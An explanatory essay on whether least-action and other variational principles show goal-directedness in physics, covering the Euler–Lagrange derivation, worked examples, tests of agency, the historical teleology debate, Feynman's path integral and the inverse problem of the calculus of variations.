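# Do least-action and variational principles imply agency in physics?

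## What is a variational principle, and what would make a system agent-like?

A ball thrown into the air obeys a least-action principle. Of all the ways it could leave the hand and return in the same time, it takes the one that minimizes a quantity called the action. Some writers conclude that the ball has a goal, though a very minimal one.

The least-action principle is one of many variational principles. A variational principle is a rule that picks out a path, a state or a probability distribution as the stationary point of some quantity, where small changes leave the quantity unaltered to a first approximation. Maupertuis, Euler and Lagrange worked out the first versions for mechanics in the eighteenth century, Hamilton gave the rule its modern form in the 1830s, and David Hilbert derived the equations of general relativity from one in 1915. Physicists can put so much of their subject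 in this form that a conclusion about the ball would apply far more widely. The biologist Michael Levin accepts the wider conclusion in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022) and describes a minimal goal-directedness throughout physics. Whether he is right depends partly on the mathematics and partly on what a system must do to count as an agent.

### Varying a path

A path here is a complete motion: a position for every moment between a start time t₁ and an end time t₂. At each moment a body on the path has kinetic energy, ½mv² for a mass m moving at speed v, and potential energy, which near the ground is mgy for a body at height y under gravitational acceleration g. In simple mechanics the Lagrangian, L, is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. Adding it up over time gives the action, S:

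S = ∫ L dt, from t₁ to t₂

Each path therefore has a single number, its action. According to the least-action principle, the path a system takes is the one whose action is stationary among paths with the same start, end and duration.

Richard Feynman explains why the action subtracts potential energy from kinetic energy in *A special lecture*, a chapter of his physics lectures. He starts with a body that no force acts on, whose action is its kinetic energy added up over time. All the candidate paths cover the same distance in the same time, so they have the same average velocity. Any speeding up and slowing down raises the average squared speed, so steady motion has the lowest action. With gravity, time spent high up lowers the action because potential energy is subtracted, but a body has to move fast to get high and come back in the time allowed, which raises the action. A thrown body follows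 the path that balances these two effects to give the lowest total action.

To find that balance in general, take the true path x(t) and add a small wobble η(t) that is zero at both ends. The Lagrangian depends on the position x and the velocity ẋ, so to first order the action changes by

δS = ∫ [ (∂L/∂x) η + (∂L/∂ẋ) η̇ ] dt

Integration by parts moves the time derivative off the wobble. It also produces a term from the two end points, which vanishes because η is zero there. What remains is

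δS = ∫ [ ∂L/∂x − d/dt (∂L/∂ẋ) ] η dt

"Stationary" means that δS is zero for every possible wobble. Feynman's argument for the last step uses a wobble that is zero except for a brief blip around one moment. The integral then comes down to the value of the bracket at that moment times the size of the blip, so the bracket must be zero there. Since the blip could have come at any moment, the bracket must be zero throughout:

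d/dt (∂L/∂ẋ) = ∂L/∂x

This is the Euler–Lagrange equation. With L = ½mẋ² − V(x), where V is the potential energy, it becomes mẍ = −V′(x), which is Newton's law that mass times acceleration equals force. So the least-action principle and Newton's law give the same motions for forces that come from a potential.

The derivation requires only that the first-order change in the action be zero, not that the action be a minimum. Feynman warns that "least" is shorthand for this condition. For a mass on a spring, over any period longer than half an oscillation, some small changes to the true path raise the action and others lower it, but the mass still obeys the Euler–Lagrange equation.

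### A throw that lasts two seconds

Suppose a ball of 1 kg leaves the hand and returns to it 2 seconds later, with g = 10 m/s². Newton's law gives its height in metres as y = 10t − 5t²: it starts at 10 m/s and peaks at 5 m. For rivals, take the family of trial paths y = a(10t − 5t²), in which the number a stretches or flattens the throw. All of them begin and end at height zero at the right times. The velocity on such a path is a(10 − 10t), so the kinetic energy adds up over the two seconds to 33.3a². The potential energy is 10y, and it adds up to 66.7a. The action is the difference:

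S = 33.3a² − 66.7a, in joule-seconds

| a | Greatest height | Action (J·s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the ball stays in the hand) | 0 m | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 m | −25 |
| 1 (the real throw) | 5 m | −33.3 |
| 1.5 | 7.5 m | −25 |
| 2 | 10 m | 0 |

The action is lowest at a = 1. The table covers only one family of parabolas, but in uniform gravity the real throw has the least action of all paths. Adding a wobble η to it raises the action by exactly ∫ ½mη̇² dt, which is positive unless there is no wobble.

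Taylor and Tuleja (2003), in *Principle of Least Action Interactive*, set the same exercise with an apple that must return to the hand after 3 seconds. They impose the return as a condition of the problem, and the principle then determines the motion between launch and catch.

The words "action" and "least" also appear in arguments about quite different quantities. Mechanical action is the integral of the Lagrangian along a path. Path surprisal, also called the Onsager–Machlup action, is the negative logarithm of the probability that a system under random noise takes a given path, so the path of least surprisal is the most probable one. Variational free energy, which is not the free energy of thermodynamics, is an upper bound on the surprisal of a state (the negative logarithm of its probability). Statisticians use it when exact Bayesian inference is too hard.

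The free energy principle, the thesis that systems which persist behind a statistical boundary can be described as minimising variational free energy, is therefore different from the rule that the ball obeys. Applying a conclusion about mechanical action to free energy, or the reverse, requires an argument. The technical term "action" is also unrelated to action in the sense of a deed.

### Four tests of agency

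There is no settled definition of an agent to apply to the ball. The John Templeton Foundation (2023), in a report on agency in biology, describes agency as the capacity to make goal-directed changes to oneself and one's environment, and adds that the field lacks a widely accepted theory of what that capacity is or how it arises. Definitions vary just as widely among writers on physics. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, place their notion midway between a weak one they find in the physicist Carlo Rovelli and a strong one they find in the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. Writers tend to conflate four tests of agency, so it helps to separate them and apply each to a planet, a household thermostat and a bacterium.

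A system passes the description test if someone can write down a quantity that its behaviour makes stationary, smallest or largest. The planet passes because its orbit makes the action stationary. The thermostat passes because it narrows the gap between the room's temperature and the setting, and a bacterium that swims towards food passes because it raises the concentration of food around it.

A test that every system passes cannot distinguish agents from other systems, so several writers also expect a description in terms of goals or cognition to have some advantage over the alternatives. Levin declines to credit a thermos flask with knowing whether to keep its contents hot or cold, since no model of the flask's cognition predicts its behaviour better than thermodynamics does. But Newton's laws alone do not predict where a live mouse at the top of a hill will go, and a model of its navigation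 and goals does better. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, likewise count it in favour of goal-directed explanations that they can be shorter and need less computation than algorithmic ones. On this stricter reading, a planet's least-action principle gives little reason to call the planet agent-like, because the principle predicts the same orbit as Newton's law.

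A system passes the convergence test if it reaches a target even when something pushes it off course. The thermostat passes because it keeps the heating on for longer when someone opens a window in winter. *Mind Everywhere* (Levin and Resnik, 2026) counts it as an agent on similar grounds. The paper defines an agent as a system with the capacity to promote its goals, and at the low end of the scale it requires only persistence and plasticity in promoting them. The bacterium also passes, at least on average, since it resumes its climb towards food after being knocked off course.

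The planet and the ball both fail this test because neither corrects for a disturbance. If an asteroid strikes the planet, it settles into a slightly different orbit and stays there. If a gust carries the ball away from the hand, it lands somewhere else, on a path whose action is stationary between the new end points. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* (Watson, 2023) draws the same contrast. It treats the ability to go round an obstacle, moving away from a goal for a while in order to reach it later, as a hallmark of intelligent behaviour, and gives the least-action principle as an example of going directly to the goal.

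Still, some odd systems pass the convergence test. A marble in a bowl with friction settles back at the bottom after every push. If that is enough, any stable equilibrium is a goal. Barandiaran (2025) resists equating the two in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, where he describes agents as a distinct kind of cause, with goals in place of equilibria and norms in place of laws.

To pass the model test, a system needs internal states that select its actions by their predicted results. A chess program passes when it works out the positions that would follow from each move and chooses a move accordingly. A planet fails because nothing inside it selects its motion. An ordinary thermostat also fails, since it only compares the present temperature with the setting. A newer one that has learned how long the house takes to warm up, and starts the boiler early, passes to a limited degree. The bacterium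 changes the rotation of its flagella in response to a rising or falling concentration. It has no map of the space it swims in, and whether its response involves a prediction is debatable.

The autonomy test is the most demanding, because a system passes only if it maintains its own boundary. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) gives the fullest version, which has three conditions. The first, individuality, requires that the system itself, not an observer, mark off what belongs to it. A table, a pen and a lamp form a "workplace" only for the person who uses them, whereas a cell builds its own membrane. A regress argument supports this condition. If an agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, the observer, being an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end.

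Interactional asymmetry is their term for the requirement that the system, at least some of the time, change how it and its surroundings affect each other. In their example, someone who slips off a cliff and someone who dives from it move in nearly the same way once they are in the air, because gravity and air resistance govern both falls. The difference is that the diver's muscles ended the contact with the ground. By the same reasoning, the agency in the case of the ball belongs to the thrower. A spring could launch the ball at the same velocity, and it would follow the same parabola.

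The last condition is normativity. The change must serve a norm that arises from the system's own organisation, so that the system can succeed or fail by it. The tremors of Parkinson's disease originate in the patient's body but serve none of the patient's norms. When a mother cat warms her kitten, this serves the kitten's own norm, but the mother does the warming. A bacterium that swims towards food in a way that depends on its metabolism meets all three conditions. A planet does not, and Barandiaran and colleagues remark that planets cannot "fail" to follow the laws of nature.

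They use these conditions to define an agent as a network of processes that regulates its exchanges with its surroundings in ways that help to keep it going. Each process depends on others in the network and would run down without them. An agent need not be alive. They reach the conditions by asking what people ordinarily mean by agency, and they offer the definition as a proposal open to revision. A planet's failure to meet this definition is therefore good evidence that it lacks agency in the ordinary sense, but does not rule out some weaker notion that physicists might find useful.

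| | Description | Convergence | Model | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Ordinary thermostat | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| Bacterium | passes | passes | disputable | passes |

The tests cannot be ranked so that passing a higher one implies passing those below it. The chess program passes the model test but fails the autonomy test, because it does nothing to keep itself in existence. The bacterium is autonomous but may have no model.

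### Two claims that need separate arguments

The universal claim is that every physical system is an agent to some degree. The inevitability claim is that every non-trivial universe whose states change according to laws contains agents somewhere at some time. People who like one claim often like the other, but neither implies the other until someone defines what counts as an agent.

If every universe with laws of motion sooner or later produces something like a bacterium, then the inevitability claim is true by the autonomy test. But the planets in those universes fail the same test, so the universal claim is false. Deriving the universal claim from the inevitability claim requires an extra premise, such as that a whole can be an agent only if its parts already are, to a lesser degree. Levin holds something close to this. He argues that it is hopeless to look for a bright line between true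 cognition and "just physics", because evolution and bioengineering supply intermediate forms between any two creatures. But agency could increase gradually from zero, so the lack of a bright line does not settle whether some systems have none.

If every system in our universe is an agent by the description test, that is because our laws of motion have an action. Another universe might have laws without one, so we would need a separate argument that its systems are agents. Even in our universe, passing the description test does not show that any system is an agent by the standard of autonomy, which may be the standard a defender of inevitability has in mind.

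Both gaps close if we assume that every possible physical system is an agent to some degree and that any degree is enough. Agency is then inevitable, because a non-trivial universe contains at least one system. But this makes the inevitability claim very weak, since a universe containing only two particles circling each other forever would satisfy it.

The two claims would also be refuted in different ways. A single planet with no goal would refute the universal claim. To refute the inevitability claim, a critic has to describe an entire universe, with laws of motion and things that move, in which no agent ever appears.

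## Does a particle on a least-action path aim at its end point?

The universal claim gets much of its appeal from how people state the least-action principle. They fix where the ball starts and ends, and the principle gives the path between, so the ball seems to aim at its end point. That would be a case for teleology, which explains what happens by the end it serves or aims at. Philosophers were already arguing about teleology in optics decades before anyone stated a least-action principle.

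### From least time to least action

In 1662 Pierre de Fermat showed that light travels between two points along the path that takes the least time. Light is slower in water than in air, so a ray that passes from air into water bends, staying in the air longer than it would on a straight line. *The principle of least action and teleological explanation in physics* (Glick, 2023) repeats Feynman's comparison of the ray to a lifeguard. The lifeguard reaches a swimmer soonest by running some way along the beach before entering the sea, because running is faster than swimming.

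A short calculation gives the amount of bending. Suppose the light starts at a height a above the water and ends at a depth b below the surface, a horizontal distance d away. It moves at speed v₁ in air and v₂ in water, and it crosses the surface at a horizontal distance x from its start. The journey takes a time

t = √(a² + x²)/v₁ + √(b² + (d − x)²)/v₂

The time is least where a small shift in x leaves it unchanged to first order, which happens when

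sin α / v₁ = sin β / v₂

Here α and β are the angles between the ray and the vertical in air and in water. This is Snell's law of refraction. Descartes had already published a derivation of it in 1637, using an analogy with colliding balls.

The calculation starts from the light's end point, but light leaving a lamp has not yet met the water. It would seem to need to know its destination and what lies on the way. Glick quotes Feynman asking about the light, "Does it smell the nearby paths, and check them against each other?"

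Leibniz nevertheless defended explanation by ends, or final causes. He wrote in 1686 that Descartes's demonstration by pushes and collisions was "not nearly as good" as Fermat's, and he suspected that Descartes would never have found the law of refraction without hearing of Snell's discovery in Holland. But this argument is about how people find laws, and it doesn't answer Feynman's question. Christiaan Huygens had offered an answer in 1678 with his wave theory. Every point that the disturbance reaches becomes the source of a new spherical wave, and the sum of these waves determines where the light goes. If the waves travel more slowly in water, Fermat's principle follows without assuming that any part of the wave has a destination.

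The French mathematician Pierre Louis Maupertuis returned to final causes in 1744. He accepted Newton's view that light consists of particles that move faster in a denser medium. If so, least time predicts the wrong refraction. He proposed that light instead minimises ∫ mv ds, each particle's mass times its speed times the distance it covers, summed along the path. This quantity differs from the integral of the Lagrangian, so it is best called Maupertuis's action. Veldman (2023), in *Mathematizing Metaphysics*, reports that Maupertuis called it "the true expense of Nature" and thought that God had given nature the goal of working as economically as possible.

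Minimising Maupertuis's action at the surface of the water gives v₁ sin α = v₂ sin β, which is Fermat's law with the speeds swapped. But Maupertuis also thought that light was faster in water, whereas Fermat thought, correctly, that it was slower. The two differences cancel, so both men predict that the ray bends towards the vertical. Refraction alone could therefore not show which quantity, if any, nature economises.

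Leonhard Euler wrote down an equivalent principle for particles under various forces, probably before Maupertuis did, and hoped that an inquiry into final causes would one day explain it. Joseph-Louis Lagrange generalised their work and dropped the metaphysics. He required only that the action be stationary and regarded the principle as a simple result of the laws of mechanics.

### What went wrong with nature's budget

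Historians disagree about what this episode shows. Jeffrey McDonough argued in 2020 that teleology had a significant role in eighteenth-century physics, long after the Scientific Revolution had supposedly ended it, and he used the least-action principle as evidence. Veldman thinks that Maupertuis's teleology failed within about ten years because nobody could put it into consistent mathematics. For Maupertuis to be right, action had to be a quantity that natural processes use up, and every physical process had to use as little of it as possible.

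If nature saves action, then action needs a fixed zero and a fixed sign. Euler found that reversing the sign of Maupertuis's action made no difference to the results, and that its level depended on an arbitrary constant. Since distance is speed times time, the action ∫ mv ds also equals ∫ mv² dt. The quantity mv² was Leibniz's *vis viva*, or living force, which he held to be conserved. Patrick d'Arcy, a persistent critic of Maupertuis, asked whether nature was supposed to be saving this quantity or keeping it constant.

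D'Arcy and Jean d'Alembert also pointed out that light reflecting from a concave mirror can take the path with the most action among its neighbours. For example, suppose a mirror forms an arc of a circle with a radius of 1 m, and the middle of the mirror is directly below the circle's centre. A lamp is half a metre to the left of the centre, and a target is half a metre to the right. Light from the lamp travels 2.24 m to the target by bouncing off the middle of the mirror. A path that bounces 30 degrees further along the arc, on either side, is only 2.19 m long. Light has the same speed on both paths, so the longer path also takes more time and has more of Maupertuis's action.

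Veldman does not think the mirror was enough to refute Maupertuis. A determined metaphysician could have said that nature prefers a minimum and takes one whenever the mirror's shape allows. But this would have meant giving up the claim that a single rule covers everything, which was already doubtful. A balanced lever does not move, so its action is zero wherever the fulcrum is. In a collision, the problem is to find the speeds afterwards, and comparing paths does not give them. Maupertuis wrote a separate version of his principle for each case.

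Euler tried to prove that the version for bodies at rest and the version for bodies in motion were equivalent. At one step he assumed that nature's intention to be sparing at rest must extend to motion. His result had the sign reversed, so that nature minimised a constant minus the action, which means it maximised the action. Euler remarked that the difference between a maximum and a minimum does not matter in nature, even though his proof had relied on nature's intention to be sparing.

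Veldman's explanation fits d'Alembert and Lagrange well, since both complained in print that Maupertuis's applications were arbitrary. It is less secure for Euler, who never publicly withdrew his support. Veldman infers that Euler changed his mind because he was silent about teleology after 1753, even in a popular letter about the principle in 1760. McDonough could still be partly right if Veldman is right, because teleology could have helped people find the principle and then failed to explain it.

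### When the true path is not a minimum

The concave mirror doesn't rule out a weaker form of teleology. Leibniz thought that natural changes were the "most determined" ones, for which some quantity is either smallest or largest, so a path with the most action would fit his view. But a mass on a spring can follow a path whose action is neither a minimum nor a maximum, which is a problem for this version too.

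The potential energy of such a mass is ½mω²x², where x is its distance from the resting position and ω is its angular frequency, 2π divided by the time it takes for one full oscillation. Its Lagrangian is therefore ½mẋ² − ½mω²x². Suppose someone observes it from time 0 to time T. Take its true path and add a wobble η that is zero at both ends. The first-order terms vanish because the true path obeys the Euler–Lagrange equation, and the remaining change in the action is exactly

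ΔS = ∫ (½mη̇² − ½mω²η²) dt, from 0 to T

The speed of the wobble raises the action and its size lowers it. For a single bump of height ε, η = ε sin(πt/T), the squares of the sine and the cosine both average one half over the interval, so

ΔS = (mε²T/4)(π²/T² − ω²)

Half an oscillation takes a time π/ω. If T is shorter than that, the bracket is positive and the bump raises the action. If T is longer, the bracket is negative and the bumped path has less action than the path the mass actually takes. A quicker wobble, sin(nπt/T), replaces π² in the bracket with n²π², so for any T, a large enough n makes the change in action positive. When T is longer than π/ω, the true path is therefore a saddle point, not a minimum or a maximum, because some small changes to it raise the action and others lower it.

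The table gives the change in action for a 1 kg mass that completes an oscillation in 2 seconds, with a wobble 10 cm high.

| Time observed | Single bump (J·s) | Wobble up and then down, n = 2 (J·s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | +0.037 | +0.185 |
| 1 s (half an oscillation) | 0 | +0.074 |
| 1.5 s | −0.021 | +0.029 |

So the action over the first 1.5 seconds is neither smallest nor largest, and Leibniz's version fails along with Maupertuis's. The rows of the table describe the same motion over different lengths of time. If the mass were trying to minimise the action, it would be succeeding over the first half-second and failing over the first 1.5 seconds.

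The action is a minimum if the path is short enough, as Katzav (2004) notes in *Dispositions and the Principle of Least Action*. One could therefore still argue that the mass economises on action, but only over each short stretch of its motion. The distant end point, which made the motion look purposeful, would then no longer matter. Over ever shorter stretches, the rule reduces to the Euler–Lagrange equation, which holds at each moment separately.

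### Where the end point comes from

Terekhovich (2015), in *Metaphysics of the Principle of Least Action*, contrasts what Newton and Hamilton would need to know about a falling apple. Newton would ask for its current position and velocity, and work out where it goes next. Hamilton would ask for its position at the start and at some later time, and work out the path between them. Both get the same path, but Hamilton has to know the later position in advance, while Newton predicts it.

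When a ball is thrown upwards at 10 m/s, its position and velocity as it leaves the hand already fix the rest of its motion, including its return after 2 seconds. Hamilton's extra information, that the path ends at the catch, comes from whoever set the problem. They could as easily have chosen the point 3.75 m up that the ball passes after half a second, or the top of its flight at 5 m. The path to each of these points also has stationary action, so the principle gives no reason to single out the catch as the ball's destination.

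The same goes for light. A lamp shines in many directions, and most of its light never reaches the target. Fermat's principle describes the path of the light that does. Glick argues that the principle takes both ends of the path as premises and explains only the route between them. By contrast, a person's thirst can explain why they went to the kitchen at all.

The start and the end also have the same role in the mathematics, since the wobble must be zero at both. If fixing the end made it the ball's goal, fixing the start would make the moment of the throw a goal too, and the ball would be aiming at something that had already happened.

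Sometimes the two end points do not even determine the path. If the mass on the spring starts 30 cm to the right of its resting position, then after half an oscillation it will be 30 cm to the left, whatever its initial velocity. Infinitely many motions join those two events, all with stationary action, and only the initial velocity determines which one happens. No path of stationary action from the same starting point ends anywhere else at that moment. D'Arcy had already complained that the principle does not always determine a unique path.

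### How the path integral explains stationary action

Even if the end point comes from the person who states the problem, it is odd that a comparison with paths the particle didn't take gives the right answer. Quantum mechanics explains why it does. In Feynman's path-integral method, physicists calculate the probability that a particle starting at one place will arrive at another by adding up contributions from all the paths between the two. A path with action S contributes the complex number e^(iS/ħ), where ħ, the reduced Planck constant, is about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds.

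Each path's contribution can be pictured as an arrow. All the arrows have the same length, and an arrow's direction depends on the action of its path, turning a full circle for every 2πħ increase in action. Placing the arrows head to tail adds them, and the square of the distance from the first tail to the last head gives the probability of arrival.

Near a path of stationary action, a small change to the path barely alters the action, so the arrows of neighbouring paths point in almost the same direction and reinforce one another. Elsewhere, a small change alters the action a lot, so neighbouring arrows point in all directions and cancel.

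The trial throws of the 1 kg ball peak at a height of 5a metres, and their action exceeds that of the real throw by 33.3(a − 1)² joule-seconds. Throws that peak within about 10⁻¹⁷ m of the true 5 m, less than a hundredth of the width of a proton, have arrows that point roughly the same way. Around a throw that peaks at 7.5 m, changing the height by only 10⁻³⁴ m turns the arrow through a full circle, so the arrows there cancel almost perfectly. For an electron in an atom, the action can be comparable with ħ. Many different paths then contribute, and the electron has no single path like the ball's.

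The path integral also explains why the action must be stationary but need not be a minimum. Arrows line up around a saddle point as well as they do around a minimum. We should therefore expect cases like the mass on the spring, which would be puzzling if nature minimized action.

The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem concludes in *Causation in Science* (2018) that Feynman's explanation completely defeats the teleological reading of least action. The ball follows its path because the contributions from other paths cancel, so we need not suppose that it compared the paths and chose one.

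Glick disputes almost every step of this. The derivation idealises by treating ħ as vanishingly small. Quantum theory had to agree with least action for large objects, because least action already gave correct predictions, so the agreement does not show which explains the other. Even a principle that follows from something deeper can describe real dependence in nature. Glick's most telling objection is that it is unclear whether anything physical interferes when the paths cancel. When ripples on a pond interfere, something happens in the water, but Feynman's paths run through configuration space, an abstract space in which one point gives the positions of all the particles. Feynman himself seems to have regarded the paths as a device for making predictions.

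These objections show that the path integral does not supply an ordinary causal mechanism, but Ben-Menahem's conclusion can hold without one. The path integral gives an amplitude for every possible place of arrival, and none of these places is a target. Glick does not reintroduce a target either.

### A constraint on whole histories

Glick himself proposes that least action limits which complete histories are possible. He takes the idea from the philosopher Marc Lange, who calls this kind of explanation "explanation by constraint". Lange's main example is the conservation of energy. If conservation is a constraint, it would still have held had the forces of nature been different. Glick thinks least action is similarly resilient, because it survived the change from Newton's mechanics to relativity with only a change of Lagrangian. The same fact impressed Max Planck, who ranked the principle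 highest among physical laws.

A constraint of this kind applies to later times as well as earlier ones, and it explains the ball's motion without citing an earlier cause. But it does not imply that the ball has a goal. Few people think that a planet aims to conserve energy, and Glick sees no more reason to infer an aim from least action.

Glick considers two ways of restoring the aim. The first treats each point on the path as an intermediate goal, chosen as the best way to reach the last point. But the last point need have nothing good or special about it, so there is little good in being the best way to reach it. The second says the goal is for the whole history to have a stationary action. Glick is willing to call this teleology in a broad sense, but he cannot see what makes a stationary action better than any other. It would also be a strange goal for a ball, because it describes the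 ball's entire flight and is not something the ball could reach.

Whether least action is a constraint remains open. Lange says people have more often treated it as a coincidence, something that happens to follow from the laws we have. There is also a limit to how different the laws could be with the principle still holding, since some equations of motion, as usually written, have no Lagrangian.

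### Possible paths, powers and regularities

Terekhovich takes the untravelled paths more seriously than Glick does. He suggests that a particle moves along all its possible histories at once in a "possible" realm, and that only one of them becomes actual. The rest have what he calls essence without existence. The idea comes from Leibniz, who held that all possible things strive to exist and that those with the most essence succeed. Terekhovich treats the action as a physical measure of essence, so the history with the least action has the most essence and becomes actual.

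The mass on the spring counts against this. After 1.5 seconds there are neighbouring histories with less action than the actual one, and on Terekhovich's measure they should have become actual instead. He does allow that the action is sometimes a maximum, but here it is neither a maximum nor a minimum. Accepting the path integral doesn't require believing in his possible realm either, because it is mathematically equivalent to Schrödinger's wave equation, which physicists can solve without listing any paths. Even if he were right, the striving would belong to the histories, so the particle would not be aiming at anything.

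If anything in the ball corresponds to an aim, it is presumably a disposition, a power to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, as salt has the power to dissolve in water. Some philosophers hold that such powers are fundamental and account for all physical change. Katzav argues that these philosophers cannot accept the principle of least action. The principle compares paths that a particle might have taken from the same start, with the same mass and velocity. But if a particle's powers are part of what makes it the particle it is, only one of those paths was possible. He adds that least action explains why things have the powers they have, whereas these philosophers hold that nothing deeper explains them.

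Ellis (2005), in *Katzav on the limitations of dispositionalism*, replies that every physical system belongs to one global kind, and that obeying the least-action principle is part of that kind's essence. Smart and Thébault (2015), in *Dispositions and the principle of least action revisited*, find this somewhat ad hoc, because it raises the question of why the kind has that essence. They prefer the philosopher Alexander Bird's answer that the other paths need only be logically possible, meaning they can be described without contradiction, and that a believer in powers can accept this.

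This seems to answer Katzav's first argument. Calculating the action of a path requires writing the path down, and one can write down paths that no particle could follow. His second argument depends on whether least action explains the equations of motion or they explain it. He supports it by noting that physicists usually derive the equations from least action and seldom do the reverse. Smart and Thébault reply that how physicists usually calculate is poor evidence about what explains what. Hilbert used an action to reach the equations of general relativity, but Einstein reached them by a different route. More recently, *Dispositions and the Least Action Principle* (2022) defends fundamental powers by identifying them with the charges through which things interact.

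Followers of David Hume have less difficulty with the least-action principle. They hold that laws are regularities, and that the fundamental laws summarise the world with the best balance of simplicity and strength. *On the Metaphysics of Least Action* (Smart and Thébault, 2015) suggests that least action could be the most fundamental law in such a summary, since the equations of motion follow from it once the Lagrangian is known. On this view, the ball has no tendency to follow its path, and "least action" describes a pattern in what balls and everything else do. Smart and Thébault argue that believers in powers can accept the principle too. So someone who thinks the ball has a power directed at some outcome needs other support for it, because the principle is equally compatible with there being no such power.

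## Can every law of motion be written as a variational principle?

The ball, the light ray and the mass on a spring each have a quantity that their motion makes stationary. It is less clear that a pendulum slowing down in air has one, because friction does not come from a potential energy. If only some laws of motion have an action, having one could be significant, but if every law has one, every system passes the description test and passing it means little.

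Mathematicians call this question the inverse problem of the calculus of variations. It starts with the equations of motion and looks for a Lagrangian that yields them, the reverse of the usual derivation. The Lagrangian may be any function of the positions, the velocities and the time, not only kinetic minus potential energy.

### The Helmholtz conditions

Hermann von Helmholtz posed the problem in 1887. Suppose a system has coordinates q₁, q₂ and so on, and its equations of motion require certain expressions E₁, E₂ and so on to be zero. If these equations come from an action, each expression is the derivative of the action with respect to one coordinate. Differentiating twice gives the same result in either order, so the expressions must satisfy a symmetry, which Gitman and Kupriyanov (2007), in *On the action principle for a system of differential equations*, write in this form:

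δEᵢ(t)/δqⱼ(s) = δEⱼ(s)/δqᵢ(t)

In words, a nudge to coordinate j at time s must change expression i at time t by as much as a nudge to coordinate i at time t changes expression j at time s. Friction breaks this symmetry even with a single coordinate, because a friction term proportional to velocity changes sign when the two times are swapped. An acceleration term stays the same.

Multiplying an equation by a non-zero factor does not change its solutions, so an equation that fails this test may have the same solutions as one that passes. The modern version of the problem is therefore to look for a multiplier, an n-by-n matrix g with a non-zero determinant, that turns the n equations ẍₐ = Fₐ(t, x, ẋ) into Euler–Lagrange equations. The entries of g are the second derivatives of the Lagrangian with respect to the velocities. For a ball, g is the mass.

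*New progress in the inverse problem in the calculus of variations* (Do and Prince, 2014) lists four conditions on g, now called the Helmholtz conditions. In these conditions, D is the rate of change along a motion, N is the matrix with entries −½ ∂Fₐ/∂ẋ_b, Φ = −∂F/∂x − N² − DN, and ᵀ means swapping rows and columns.

| | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | g = gᵀ | g is symmetric, as a matrix of second derivatives must be |
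| 2 | ∂g_ab/∂ẋ_c = ∂g_ac/∂ẋ_b | third derivatives of the Lagrangian also agree in any order |
| 3 | Dg = gN + (gN)ᵀ | g changes over time in a way that makes up for velocity-dependent forces |
| 4 | gΦ = (gΦ)ᵀ | the coordinates influence one another equally, once g has weighted them |

A Lagrangian exists exactly when some g meets all four conditions. With one coordinate, only condition 3 restricts g, and some g always satisfies it. Every law of this form for a single coordinate therefore has a Lagrangian, as mathematicians knew by the end of the nineteenth century. With two or more coordinates, usually no g meets all four conditions.

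### Douglas's classification

In 1941 Douglas, in *Solution of the Inverse Problem of the Calculus of Variations*, solved the problem for two coordinates. Mathematicians had long presumed that most systems have no Lagrangian, but he remarked that nobody had yet proved it of a single example. He gave several, including this one:

ẍ = x² + y², ÿ = x

The Helmholtz conditions give a short proof. The forces do not depend on velocity, so N is zero, and by condition 3 the entries of g stay constant along each motion. Condition 4 becomes

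2y g_xx − 2x g_xy − g_yy = 0

This has to hold at every moment, so its rate of change must be zero too, and so must the rate of change of that. Since the entries of g are constant, differentiating twice gives two more equations:

ẏ g_xx − ẋ g_xy = 0

x g_xx − (x² + y²) g_xy = 0

Except at special combinations of position and velocity, these two equations hold only if g_xx and g_xy are both zero. The equation from condition 4 then requires g_yy to be zero too. Multiplying the equations of motion by a matrix of zeros gives only 0 = 0, so the system has no Lagrangian.

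A symmetric matrix for two coordinates has three independent entries. Douglas's four cases differ in how many independent constraints condition 4 and its rates of change place on those entries.

| Case | Constraints | Is there a Lagrangian? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0 | Always, with a wide choice | ẍ = 0, ÿ = 0 |
| II | 1 | Sometimes | ẍ = y, ÿ = 0 has one |
| III | 2 | Sometimes, and then essentially only one | ẍ = y², ÿ = x² has one |
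| IV | 3 | Never | ẍ = x² + y², ÿ = x |

For three or more coordinates, Do and Prince could report solutions only for some classes of system.

### Three treatments of a damped oscillator

A mass m on a spring of stiffness k, slowed by friction proportional to its velocity, obeys

mẍ + mγẋ + kx = 0

where γ sets the strength of the friction. A Lagrangian of the ordinary form, ½mẋ² − V(x), always gives mẍ = −V′(x). This has no velocity term, so no choice of V yields the damped equation.

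Since there is only one coordinate, some other Lagrangian must exist. Condition 3 reduces to Dg = γg, which g = m exp(γt) satisfies. The corresponding Lagrangian is the ordinary one multiplied by a growing factor:

L = exp(γt) (½mẋ² − ½kx²)

Its Euler–Lagrange equation is exp(γt)(mẍ + mγẋ + kx) = 0. The exponential is never zero, so the expression in brackets must be zero, which is the damped equation. But the Lagrangian depends explicitly on time, although the law of motion does not. If γ is 0.2 per second, the action weights each moment 22% more than the moment one second earlier. It is hard to see why a mass on a spring would have a goal that gives later moments more weight.

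Harry Bateman found a third way in 1931, which was to add a variable. Kaewkhao and Phantusen (2026), in *A Time-Dependent Canonical Transformation between Bateman and Doubled Caldirola–Kanai Systems*, give his Lagrangian as

L = mẋẏ + ½mγ(xẏ − yẋ) − kxy

Varying y gives the damped equation for x. Varying x gives an equation for y that differs only in the sign of the friction:

mÿ − mγẏ + ky = 0

The new variable, y, is a mirror image of the oscillator, and its swings grow as those of x die away. If γ is 0.2 per second and the spring is reasonably stiff, after 10 seconds the swings of x have shrunk to 37% of their original size, while any swings of y have grown to 2.7 times their original size.

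In Bateman's system, the equations for x and y are independent, so y can stay at zero forever while x loses energy. *Dissipative Hamilton Jacobi Dynamics and the Emergence of Quantum Wave Mechanics* (2026) describes y as a hidden partner that absorbs the energy x loses, but this can't be right in general, because y gains no energy when it stays at zero. Kaewkhao and Phantusen point out that the conserved quantity, mẋẏ + kxy, is not the sum of the two energies, and they treat y purely as an auxiliary variable.

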